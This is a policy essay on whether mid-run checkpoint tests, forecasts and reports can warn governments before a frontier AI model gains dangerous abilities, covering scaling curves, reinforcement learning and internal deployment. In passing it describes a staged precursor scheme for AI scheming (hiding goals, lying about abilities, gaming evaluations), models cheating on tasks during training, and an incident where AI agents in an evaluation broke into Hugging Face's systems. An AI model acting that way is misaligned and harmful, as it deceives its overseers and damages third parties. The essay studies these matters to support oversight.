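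| Threshold below the finished model (doublings of compute) | Day the model crosses | Day the report arrives | Days of the run left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 32 | 68 |
| 1 | 50 | 57 | 43 |
| ½ | 71 | 78 | 22 |
| ¼ | 84 | 91 | 9 |
| 0 | 100 | 107 | none |

Officials get confirmed warning early in the run if the model will end up far beyond the threshold, and such a model is presumably also more dangerous. They get no confirmed warning before training ends if the model only just reaches the threshold.

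The length of the run matters because the reporting delay is the same however long the run lasts. In a run of 8.6 months, Epoch's estimate of the maximum length, the result of a test 60 per cent of the way through would reach the government three weeks before the crossing rather than 4 days. In a run of 45 days, about as long as Olmo 3's ordinary pre-training, it would arrive two days after the crossing.

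The drawback of forecasting from day 30 is that small errors grow, because the model is still 1.24 doublings of compute away from the threshold. If each doubling adds 20 per cent less capability than forecast, the model crosses the threshold on day 88 rather than day 71. If each adds 20 per cent more, it crosses on day 61. If each adds 30 per cent less, the run ends before the model crosses, and the government has raised a false alarm. These figures assume that the testers measured the day-30 model perfectly, which they won't have done, partly because a checkpoint tends to understate what the finished model will be able to do.

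An early forecast is therefore the most likely to arrive in time, but officials also have the most reason to doubt it. They could use it to justify modest precautions, such as asking the developer to tighten security, and wait for later checkpoints before considering a pause. Under the logarithmic assumption, capability rises three times as fast on day 30 as on day 90, so waiting is informative at first, but successive results differ little towards the end of the run.

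### Sudden gains and extra chips

Extrapolation works only if there is a trend to extend. Suppose instead that the model shows no sign of the dangerous ability until day 71, when it suddenly has it. The day-30 forecast and the day-60 report would both be falsely reassuring. If the developer tests a checkpoint every 30 days, the day-90 test is the first to find the ability, and the government hears about it on day 97. Weekly tests would bring this forward to day 84, still 13 days after the ability appeared. More frequent testing therefore helps a good deal in this case, whereas it adds little to an early forecast when capability rises smoothly.

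DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero included a jump of this sort. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the engineers doubled the maximum length of the model's answers from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's scores and the length of its answers rose sharply at that point. Nobody could have predicted the jump from the earlier scores alone, but the engineers knew the change was coming and may well have expected it to help. A mid-run report that listed planned changes to the training procedure might have given better warning than one more test result.

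Some gains look sudden because the test is too coarse. Ettinger and colleagues explain that models trained with little compute often score no better than chance on mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, and that noise hides small differences between them. The Olmo team therefore compared small models using a finer measure, based on how well a model predicts the text of each task, which detects progress before scores start to rise. A government that wanted early forecasts would benefit from asking for such measures alongside pass rates.

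Adding chips during a run causes a different problem, because the number of days elapsed no longer reliably shows how far training has progressed. If the developer of the 100-day run doubles its chips on day 50 and keeps the planned total compute, the run ends on day 75 and the model crosses the threshold on day 60. The report on the day-60 checkpoint, which would have arrived 4 days before the crossing, now arrives a week after it. The day-30 forecast gets the crossing date wrong by ten days but still gives the government a month's warning.

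Alternatively, the developer could use the extra chips to train a stronger model for the full 100 days. Total compute would be one and a half times the original plan, or about 0.6 of a doubling more. If the threshold lay 0.3 of a doubling above the model the developer first described to the government, the stronger model would become dangerous on day 87, whereas the original model would never have done so.

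Olmo 3's developers doubled their chips after nine and a half days, which cut pre-training from about 80 days to 45. They also changed how much data they trained on. For the 7-billion-parameter version, Ettinger and colleagues planned to train on 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half of the schedule to reach 5.93 trillion. For the 32-billion version, they planned 5.93 trillion and stopped at 5.5 trillion. A government would need to know how much compute the developer has used, how fast it is using it and what total it now intends, and to hear promptly when any of these changes. A developer could send these figures the same day because they need no testing. Officials could then correct the date in an early forecast long before the next checkpoint result came in.

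### Progress between models

While one developer trains a model, other models keep coming out. METR tracks their progress by their time horizon, the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. To estimate it, METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating its success rate to the time people take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the time horizon of the best public models is doubling about every 3.6 months.

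A 100-day run lasts nine-tenths of one such doubling time. If the best public model can manage 10-hour tasks when the run starts, the best one at the end can manage tasks of nearly 19 hours. Over a run of 8.6 months, the figure would rise about fivefold. These doublings include the effects of better algorithms, more post-training and better tools, so they differ from the compute doublings in the worked example. They still affect how useful a mid-run report is. Officials might use test results from the developer's previous model to judge what the new one will do, but those results are out of date by the time the new run ends. A rival may also have released a model with the same dangerous ability in the meantime, in which case pausing this run would prevent much less harm.

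The pace seems to have quickened. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period it had measured and 131 days since 2023, compared with roughly 110 now. Some of the change may come from the tests themselves, since the January update, which introduced a larger set of tasks, cut the estimate for the years since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. If algorithms are improving faster as a result, the most sensible run length also falls. With a sixfold improvement a year, the upper end of Epoch's range, the formula gives 5.7 months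 instead of 8.6.

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. The leading models are now well past that range, so a doubling today is probably a more consistent step than it was a few years ago.

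The doubling time is also more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons take more than four months to grow by that factor, longer than Grok 3's entire training run. A government could therefore know the speed of progress quite accurately and still be unable to tell whether a model will reach a given level during this run or the next one.

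## What a part-trained model reveals about the finished one

Officials need evidence from the training run itself to judge whether the finished model will be dangerous. A developer could report the compute used so far, the training loss, checkpoints' benchmark scores, their scores after brief fine-tuning, and what it observes once reinforcement learning begins. The later items are more informative, but they take longer to collect and cost more.

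### Compute and loss

Compute figures help officials put a date on a forecast, but they don't measure the quality of the data or the training method. Two runs that use the same compute can therefore produce models of very different ability.

Training loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, and developers can forecast it from small runs. If it falls faster than forecast, the model will probably be stronger than planned.

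Officials can also use loss to compare a checkpoint with models they already know. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared checkpoints of three OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. At equal loss, the three models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

This comparison works only if the training text stays the same. When Snell and colleagues compared two OpenLLaMA families trained on different text, they had to measure both on a third collection. A developer that switches to more predictable text halfway through a run will report a lower loss without having a more capable model. Officials would do better to ask for the loss on a fixed set of text that the developer never trains on. But *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that lower loss does not reliably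 mean better performance on tasks. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a new ability that affects few tokens barely changes it.

### Why a raw checkpoint scores too low

Benchmark scores are closer to what officials want to know, but a checkpoint's score usually understates how well the finished model will perform because several improvements come late.

A checkpoint saved mid-run understates the finished model's abilities partly because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers keep the rate high for much of the run to make fast progress. But each step responds to a small random sample of text, so at a high rate the weights keep overshooting their best values. Towards the end, the developer lowers the rate, the weights settle, and the loss drops below its earlier trend. To estimate this gain mid-run, the developer can copy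 the checkpoint and train the copy briefly with a falling learning rate while the main run continues. This takes extra chips and some days, but it gives officials a much fairer preview of the finished model.

Developers also tend to save their best data for the end. Olmo 3's training on high-quality text and long documents took up the last two and a half days of about 47, so monthly checkpoints would probably have missed it. The gain from this data can be large or negligible. When Meta developed Llama 3, it tried finishing the training on problems from two mathematics benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 6.4 per cent on the harder MATH. The 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved, so an official who added the small model's gain to the large model's score would have greatly overestimated its final performance.

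The third reason is that a base model cannot yet follow instructions or use tools. Agent tests require commands in an exact format, and a model that gets the format wrong scores zero regardless of what it knows. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) examines ten base models whose post-trained versions are also public. Base models score near zero on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software faults.

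Simpler coding tests avoid the format problem but can mislead in other ways. Yu and colleagues calculated how well each test's ranking of the base models matched the ranking of the post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The result was 0.83 for a test of completing code within a larger project and −0.39 for HumanEval, a well-known test of writing short functions. An official who relied on HumanEval would have predicted the final ranking less accurately than by guessing.

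Yu and colleagues' own method starts from a task that a finished agent has already solved. They replay the agent's attempt, running the software's tests after each change to the code, until they find the step at which the tests first pass. They give the base model everything before that step and measure the probability it assigns to the successful action, whether it can pick that action out from failed alternatives, and whether it can produce a working action of its own in 16 tries. The three measures matched the post-trained ranking at 0.96, 0.90 and 0.99.

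This method could work well on checkpoints, because the model never has to operate the tools from scratch. But the ten models had all finished pre-training, and officials can't tell from a ranking whether a model will cross a particular threshold. The method also needs a successful attempt to replay. For a dangerous task that no model has completed, testers would need a substitute, perhaps a record of a human expert doing it.

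### Fine-tuning a checkpoint to look ahead

A score of zero is especially unhelpful to a forecaster, since a model close to gaining an ability and a model nowhere near it can both score zero. Snell and colleagues found that they could tell these models apart by fine-tuning them on examples of the task. Fine-tuning made the ability appear at a higher loss, that is, in a less capable model than it otherwise would, and using more examples made it appear at a higher loss still.

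They modelled the score as flat until the loss falls to a point E, and rising in a straight line after that:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B,

where B is the score from guessing and A is the slope. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, roughly as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

Fine-tuning checkpoints on different amounts of data made it possible to fit the parameters k, α and C. Reducing D, the amount of fine-tuning data, to the handful of examples a tester would normally put in a prompt then gave the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

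They fitted the curve with checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, which did little or no better than chance on all four benchmarks. They then checked the forecasts against the two larger models, and all four came within 0.1 nats of the true point. They also left out the later checkpoints to measure how early a forecast was possible. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it worked with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. If these factors held within a single 100-day run and the ability appeared on the last day, a forecast would be possible by day 23 for MMLU but not until day 53 for CommonsenseQA.

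An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear after a further fall of about 0.15 nats, which they estimated would take a model of roughly 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody could check this forecast because Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 of that size. If 0.15 nats separates models that differ more than fourfold in size, a forecast that is off by only 0.1 nats can miss by a whole generation of models.

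Fine-tuning a checkpoint requires training examples of the task. For a biological weapon, those examples would themselves be dangerous, and the fine-tuned checkpoint would need tight security. Snell and colleagues also suspect that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Even so, fine-tuning is the most practical way to learn more from a checkpoint, and a regulator could reasonably ask for it whenever the raw score is near zero.

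Van Adrichem and colleagues have since forecast much further ahead by making the test easier instead of training the model. They give the model part of a worked solution and measure how its accuracy rises as they reveal more. They then fit one curve relating accuracy to both compute and the amount of help, and use it to forecast how accurate a larger model would be with no help. In another version, a stronger model that can see the solution influences each token the tested model writes.

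They used this second version, and only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, to predict the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ operations. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true figure, 25.9 per cent, while an ordinary extrapolation from the same models was 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

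The thousandfold lead, much larger than the fourfold one, came from a series of separate small models, each trained to completion on the same recipe. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained most sizes three times with different random starting points and averaged the results. With only one model per size, their average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. A frontier run's checkpoints all share one random starting point, so they would probably give less accurate forecasts. A developer could instead train the small models before the run starts. The planned-run notice could then include the forecast, and the developer would use checkpoints to correct it.

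Hints may help more directly with monitoring. When models all scored close to zero, one attempt per problem with hints ranked them about as accurately as five attempts without hints. Needing fewer attempts could save money on expensive tests. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000. They have not yet tried hints on safety tests, and the method needs a verified solution to every problem.

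### Early results from reinforcement learning

Once reinforcement learning begins, the developer can watch the model do the kind of work it will do after release. The model may start to cheat on its tasks, for instance, which no pre-training score would reveal. Such signals appeared during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The scores themselves may also be predictable.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on this question. They fitted the model's success rate R to an S-shaped curve:

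R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling the score approaches, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B how steeply the score climbs. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely matched the next 50,000. For a larger model, the first 16,000 chip-hours were enough to predict the result at 45,000.

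They achieved this with a carefully stabilised recipe, mostly on mathematics, and measured success on 1,000 problems held back from the training set. Changes to the recipe can move the ceiling: more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and longer answers slowed early progress but led to a better final result. Officials who compared two runs by their early scores could easily misjudge which was more worrying.

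Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same curve on abilities that the training did not directly target. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and a second on mathematics plus some coding problems. They fitted the curve to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute. The curve predicted later performance well for mathematics but less reliably for coding and planning.

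Up to step 200, the S-shaped curve was often almost indistinguishable from a simpler one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Afterwards the mathematics run stayed closer to the steady rise, while the mixed run levelled off. A regulator with only the early data could not have told whether the model was about to stop improving. The side effects of training were no easier to foresee. Training on the same mathematics problems moved the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many unrelated tests.

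On present evidence, officials could trust an early forecast of the skill a developer is training, over perhaps another doubling of compute, but not of a dangerous skill that emerges as a by-product. Forecasts can also arrive too late. One made halfway through R1-Zero's eight days of training and reported a week later would have reached a government about three days after the training ended.

### Abilities that appear without notice

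All these forecasts start from an ability that somebody has thought to test. Some researchers look inside the model for an earlier sign. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points, and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated sequence. Before a model can do this, it develops an internal component that attends to the previous token. Howe's alarm went off when this component passed a set strength, and the ability followed a median of 975 steps later, about 15 per cent of the training. An alarm based on training loss predicted the order in which the models would learn the ability equally well, but gave only 50 steps of warning.

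Howe fixed the rule before applying it to new models. It predicted the ability's arrival to within 150 steps for all ten models of a wider design and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84 per cent of the time the ability took to appear. If that fraction applied to a frontier run in which a dangerous ability appeared on day 71, the alarm would sound on about day 60. If reporting then took a week, four days would remain before the ability appeared.

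The rule worked because researchers already knew which component comes first and what it is for. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without copying, and trained ten models on it that could not learn to copy. The rule raised a false alarm for all ten. A combined rule, which also required early signs of copying, raised none. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows which component comes first or what else it might be useful for.

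A part-trained model may show little sign of a coming ability to someone who doesn't already know what to look for. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied public Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each size trained from ten random starting points. The models learned to repeat a string at widely different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The researchers could often bring out the ability in the checkpoint before the jump by giving it the attention patterns of the one after, so the model already had most of what it needed. But they needed the later checkpoint to know which patterns to copy.

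These results come from tiny models and simple tasks. Larger models learned earlier and more reliably, and a skill such as designing a pathogen depends on many smaller abilities, so it might develop more smoothly. This is a reason for some optimism about forecasting, but it is too weak to base a country's security on.

### Predictions that a regulator can check

Officials will struggle to interpret even good evidence if they have nothing to compare it with. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models in the US, would require the developer to supply the comparison. Before a run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the company would predict the model's test results at several checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each prediction, and justify them to a regulator. During the run, it would test the checkpoints using fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. It would run the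 tests that need the fewest resources very often and the full set less often.

If a result falls outside the predicted range, the company has to revise its later predictions. If the revised predictions point to a much more capable model, it has to strengthen security, and in an extreme case the regulator can halt the run. One example is a model that matches the world's best a third of the way through training and is still improving fast. The company has a reason to predict honestly, because predicting too high means paying for needless safeguards and predicting too low risks a pause.

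Officials can respond to a surprise without their own theory of what the scores mean. But they need to limit how wide a company's predicted ranges can be, since a company that predicts anything from 20 to 80 per cent will rarely be wrong. They also need to expect some surprises by chance. If a company reports 20 benchmarks at ten checkpoints, with ranges that should each hold 95 per cent of the time, about ten of the 200 results will fall outside them even if its forecasting is perfect.

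The scheme gives false reassurance about an ability with no known precursor, because the company predicts a score of zero and each checkpoint matches that prediction until the ability appears. *Certified Safe* concedes in a footnote that the forecasting method may not detect such abilities in advance. Unexpectedly high scores on other abilities might make officials more cautious in general, and the developer could at least detect the new ability at the first checkpoint after the jump if it has a test for it.

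### Reporting the steps towards a danger

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that companies report precursory capabilities, the skills without which a dangerous capability would be impossible, as soon as their own tests first find them. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers trace an accident back through the events that had to come before it. Developers would agree on these skills, arrange them in zones leading up to a red line, and report them to a government AI safety institute. The institute would protect the information more strictly as models came closer to the line.

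The worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the earliest zone, the model can reason about itself and the existence of oversight. Later it can reason that it is less likely to succeed if people discover its goals. After that it can pursue goals covertly and lie about its abilities, then do so under strong oversight, and finally game evaluations without anyone noticing.

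With the scheme, officials can interpret a finding, which they can't do from a benchmark score alone. But a skill can be necessary for something dangerous and also very common. Every scheming model must be able to reason about itself, for example, but many harmless models can too. Howe's false alarms arose in the same way. Skills in the later zones are better evidence, but they leave officials less time to act. A model that has reached the last zone will, by definition, pass the tests that are supposed to trigger the report.

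An ability with no known precursor would trigger no report until it appeared. The scheme would still help, because the company would then have to report the ability immediately instead of waiting for release. Pistillo and Stix found in 2024 that companies published most such information on release or later. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has, or will have, what the Act calls high-impact capabilities.

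### How often developers test during training

Requiring a company to report an ability when tests first find it achieves little if the company rarely tests. METR's comparison of safety policies describes testing during training as typical, but companies have not settled on a common interval. The clearest commitments are in early versions of three policies, which tied tests to effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms). The table applies these commitments to a 100-day run that uses five times the effective compute of the last model tested. Raw compute at the frontier grows by about that factor in a year.

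| Policy | Test after effective compute has grown | Tests before the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2-fold | Days 40 and 80 |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold | Day 80 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | None |

Better algorithms would make the tests happen sooner, and a company may well test more often than it promises. All three companies have since rewritten their policies, so a government should not rely on these multiples. Still, the multiples suggest that the companies designed their schedules to catch differences between successive generations of models, and that a regulator who wants several observations within a run will have to require them.

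Because a rule based on compute would miss most post-training, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to account for fine-tuning and similar improvements. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its interval to six months. R1-Zero's entire reinforcement learning took about eight days, roughly one-eleventh of a three-month interval.

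## Danger that arises after pre-training

The objection that reports on pre-training will miss most of the danger holds for some harms but not others. It is largely true that post-training adds much of a model's dangerous ability, and that much of the harm depends on how people use the finished model. A model that writes phishing emails, for example, does no damage until somebody sends them. But a thief who steals an unfinished model may be able to finish it.

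### What post-training adds

Reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more frequent. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe the result with a formula. If the developer keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, training pushes the probability of a response y towards

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where p₀(y) is the probability before training, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the pull back towards the original model. Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

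With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and a β of 0.1, the odds of success rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts before training would then succeed 69 per cent of the time, while one that succeeded once in a million would succeed only 2 per cent of the time. Both models would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test before training. Li and Liu note that a behaviour can seem to appear suddenly in this way, even though the model could already produce it.

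Tools can make a model more capable without changing its weights. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. A model that has to look everything up needs two searches, because it must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts don't help.

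Longer reasoning lets a model divide a problem into steps and correct its mistakes, which matters most on long tasks. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds in about one in a million attempts. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds in about 12 per cent. A moderate gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never finishes a cyberattack into one that sometimes does.

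Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that AI development becomes harder for regulators to see as developers rely less on larger pre-training runs. When developers improved their models mainly by pre-training with more compute and data, regulators could track the scarce chips and power this required, roughly predict a model's abilities from the compute and data used, and focus on a few large companies. Gains from reasoning, synthetic data or new algorithms are harder to follow. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but Caputo doubts that this threshold captures the source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators read the Act's wording very broadly.

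On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4, released the previous July. Epoch estimates that Kimi's training used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and, much less certainly, that Grok's used 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many. Grok's total is 50 times the EU's threshold, while Kimi's is below it. The top of Epoch's range for algorithmic progress is a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, which would explain less than a threefold difference over the six months between the two releases. Post-training probably accounts for some of the rest, though xAI may also have used its compute inefficiently.

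Caputo thought pre-training might come to an end, writing at a time when press reports suggested that the latest large runs had disappointed their developers. That has not happened, since frontier training compute has kept growing. He also expected developers to look for something new to scale, which would restore some predictability. The S-shaped curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning suggest that developers have partly succeeded, at least for the skills they train directly.

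### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability

How much a checkpoint can reveal depends on where the gains from post-training come from. If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities that the pre-trained model already has, a sufficiently thorough test can find them mid-run, but no amount of testing the checkpoint can find abilities that reinforcement learning creates later.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model already has. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook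 them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems before the training than after.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues took 25 school mathematics problems that the original model rarely got right and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of the problems, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning.

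Officials could use the same approach on a checkpoint. An ability that shows up in one of every hundred attempts on average has a 72 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 128. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs an estimated $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt, so 128 attempts would cost roughly $400,000 to $640,000. Testers also need a quick way to recognise success. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a test server, but not whether its design for a pathogen would work.

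Other researchers think the result doesn't carry over to agents. *KARL* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information, reports that a trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen, and presents this as evidence of new ability. But sixteen attempts is not many, since the original models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

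Zhai and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions where one search had to build on another, the model solved 77 before reinforcement learning and 81 afterwards, gaining five and losing one. On mathematics, which the training left out, it gained three and lost three. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate expert solutions to the same practice problems, it solved only 73 of the search questions. They conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks with dependent steps. But the evidence is thin. If the training had no real effect, six changes would still split at least as unevenly as five to one about one time in five. The starting model had also already been through some post-training, so a model straight out of pre-training might behave differently.

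Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) give the most convincing account of the disagreement in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained tiny models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning improved the success rate on these problems for the first attempt but not over 128 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The models could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations. Reinforcement learning on these raised the success rate over 128 attempts, and also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the models had almost never solved. Training on problems far beyond the models' ability helped little.

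The models also needed some exposure to a subject in pre-training before reinforcement learning could build on it. When an unfamiliar type of problem made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning failed to carry skills over to it, but 1 per cent was enough. A developer that removes nearly all material on pathogens from the pre-training data might therefore gain some protection, and a mid-run report could usefully describe this filtering. Nobody knows whether the percentages are similar for a frontier model.

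The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes an emerging consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. This is partly because, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes, training has nothing to reward if a model never produces a correct solution.

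A government that samples a checkpoint many times should therefore find much of what a short round of reinforcement learning would draw out. It will learn less about a long round, because as a model improves, it begins to solve some problems that were previously out of reach, and the developer can train on those next. Developers can also use distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, added new reasoning abilities. Officials could test the stronger model to see what the weaker one might learn, but only if the developer tells them which model it is using.

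A more direct approach is to give a checkpoint trial post-training. R1-Zero's eight days of reinforcement learning needed only 512 chips, about half a per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster. In the 100-day run, a developer could spend eight days training a copy of the day-60 checkpoint and another week testing it and reporting the result. By day 75, officials would have a rough idea of what the model could do after post-training. The finished model would still be stronger, and a frontier developer's full post-training is probably much longer than the trial. But the trial would provide much better evidence than a raw checkpoint's score, and it answers much of the objection about ability.

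### Use outside the company and inside it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that studying a model alone can't establish that it is safe, because the danger depends on how it is used. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish whether the sender wants it for marketing or for fraud. The danger comes from the link, the attachment or the list of recipients, which may never be in the model's input. They conclude that many of the best defences, such as spam filters, are outside the model.

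A mid-run report is limited in what it can prove because the developer cannot know who will use the model or for what. But people who run spam filters or hospital networks benefit from learning that an attack is about to get easier, because they need time to build any defences that have to be outside the model.

Some harms can occur without any outside user. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system often has fewer safeguards than a public one and far more access. It may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

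Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law. It is often unclear whether these rules apply to internal systems. The two state laws require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines that term. The federal proposal counts a model as deployed only once someone outside the developer can use it, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not cover a model that stays in-house.

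Assessments also go out of date. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the model could be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it need not report anything before its next quarterly summary. Neither state law gives regulators a way to verify that summary. The federal proposal would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know that a model warranted the request.

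In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that an unreleased research model led the attack and that OpenAI did not know about the attack for about a week.

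Testing before release could not have prevented this harm, because the harm happened during a test. Reports on post-training might have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signals, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of them could have led to a faster response. But such signals are easier to recognise in hindsight, and the outside investigators did not examine the earlier incidents during training. It is hard to say whether an official who read about them in June would have been alarmed.

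### The deadline depends on the harm

A model does not become dangerous at a single moment. A base model might fail every cyberattack test but pass them after only a week or two of reinforcement learning. It can do very little while it sits unused on the developer's servers, but it may be nearly as dangerous as the finished product if a foreign intelligence service with skilled engineers and a few hundred chips obtains a copy. Barnett allows for this by counting a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm. By that definition, a model can be dangerous before its developer begins post-training.

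A government's more practical concern is when its action has to take effect. Suppose the 100-day run is followed by 20 days of post-training. Staff begin using the model on day 120, the company releases it six weeks later, and another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model four months after that. A test on day 110 reveals a dangerous ability, and the government hears about it on day 117.

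| Harm | Deadline | Days left when the report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the base model and finishes it | Day 100 or earlier | None (at least 17 days late) |
| The model causes harm inside the company | Day 120 | 3 |
| Customers misuse the released model | Day 162 | 45 |
| Criminals use a comparable model with public weights | About day 282 | 165 |

The report comes too late to prevent an early theft, though better security could still prevent a later one. It leaves very little time to act before staff start using the model, but more than five months to prepare for copies. The July incident suggests that the deadline for preventing internal harm may be earlier than day 120, since developers often let a model act with tools during testing, before the rest of the staff has access.

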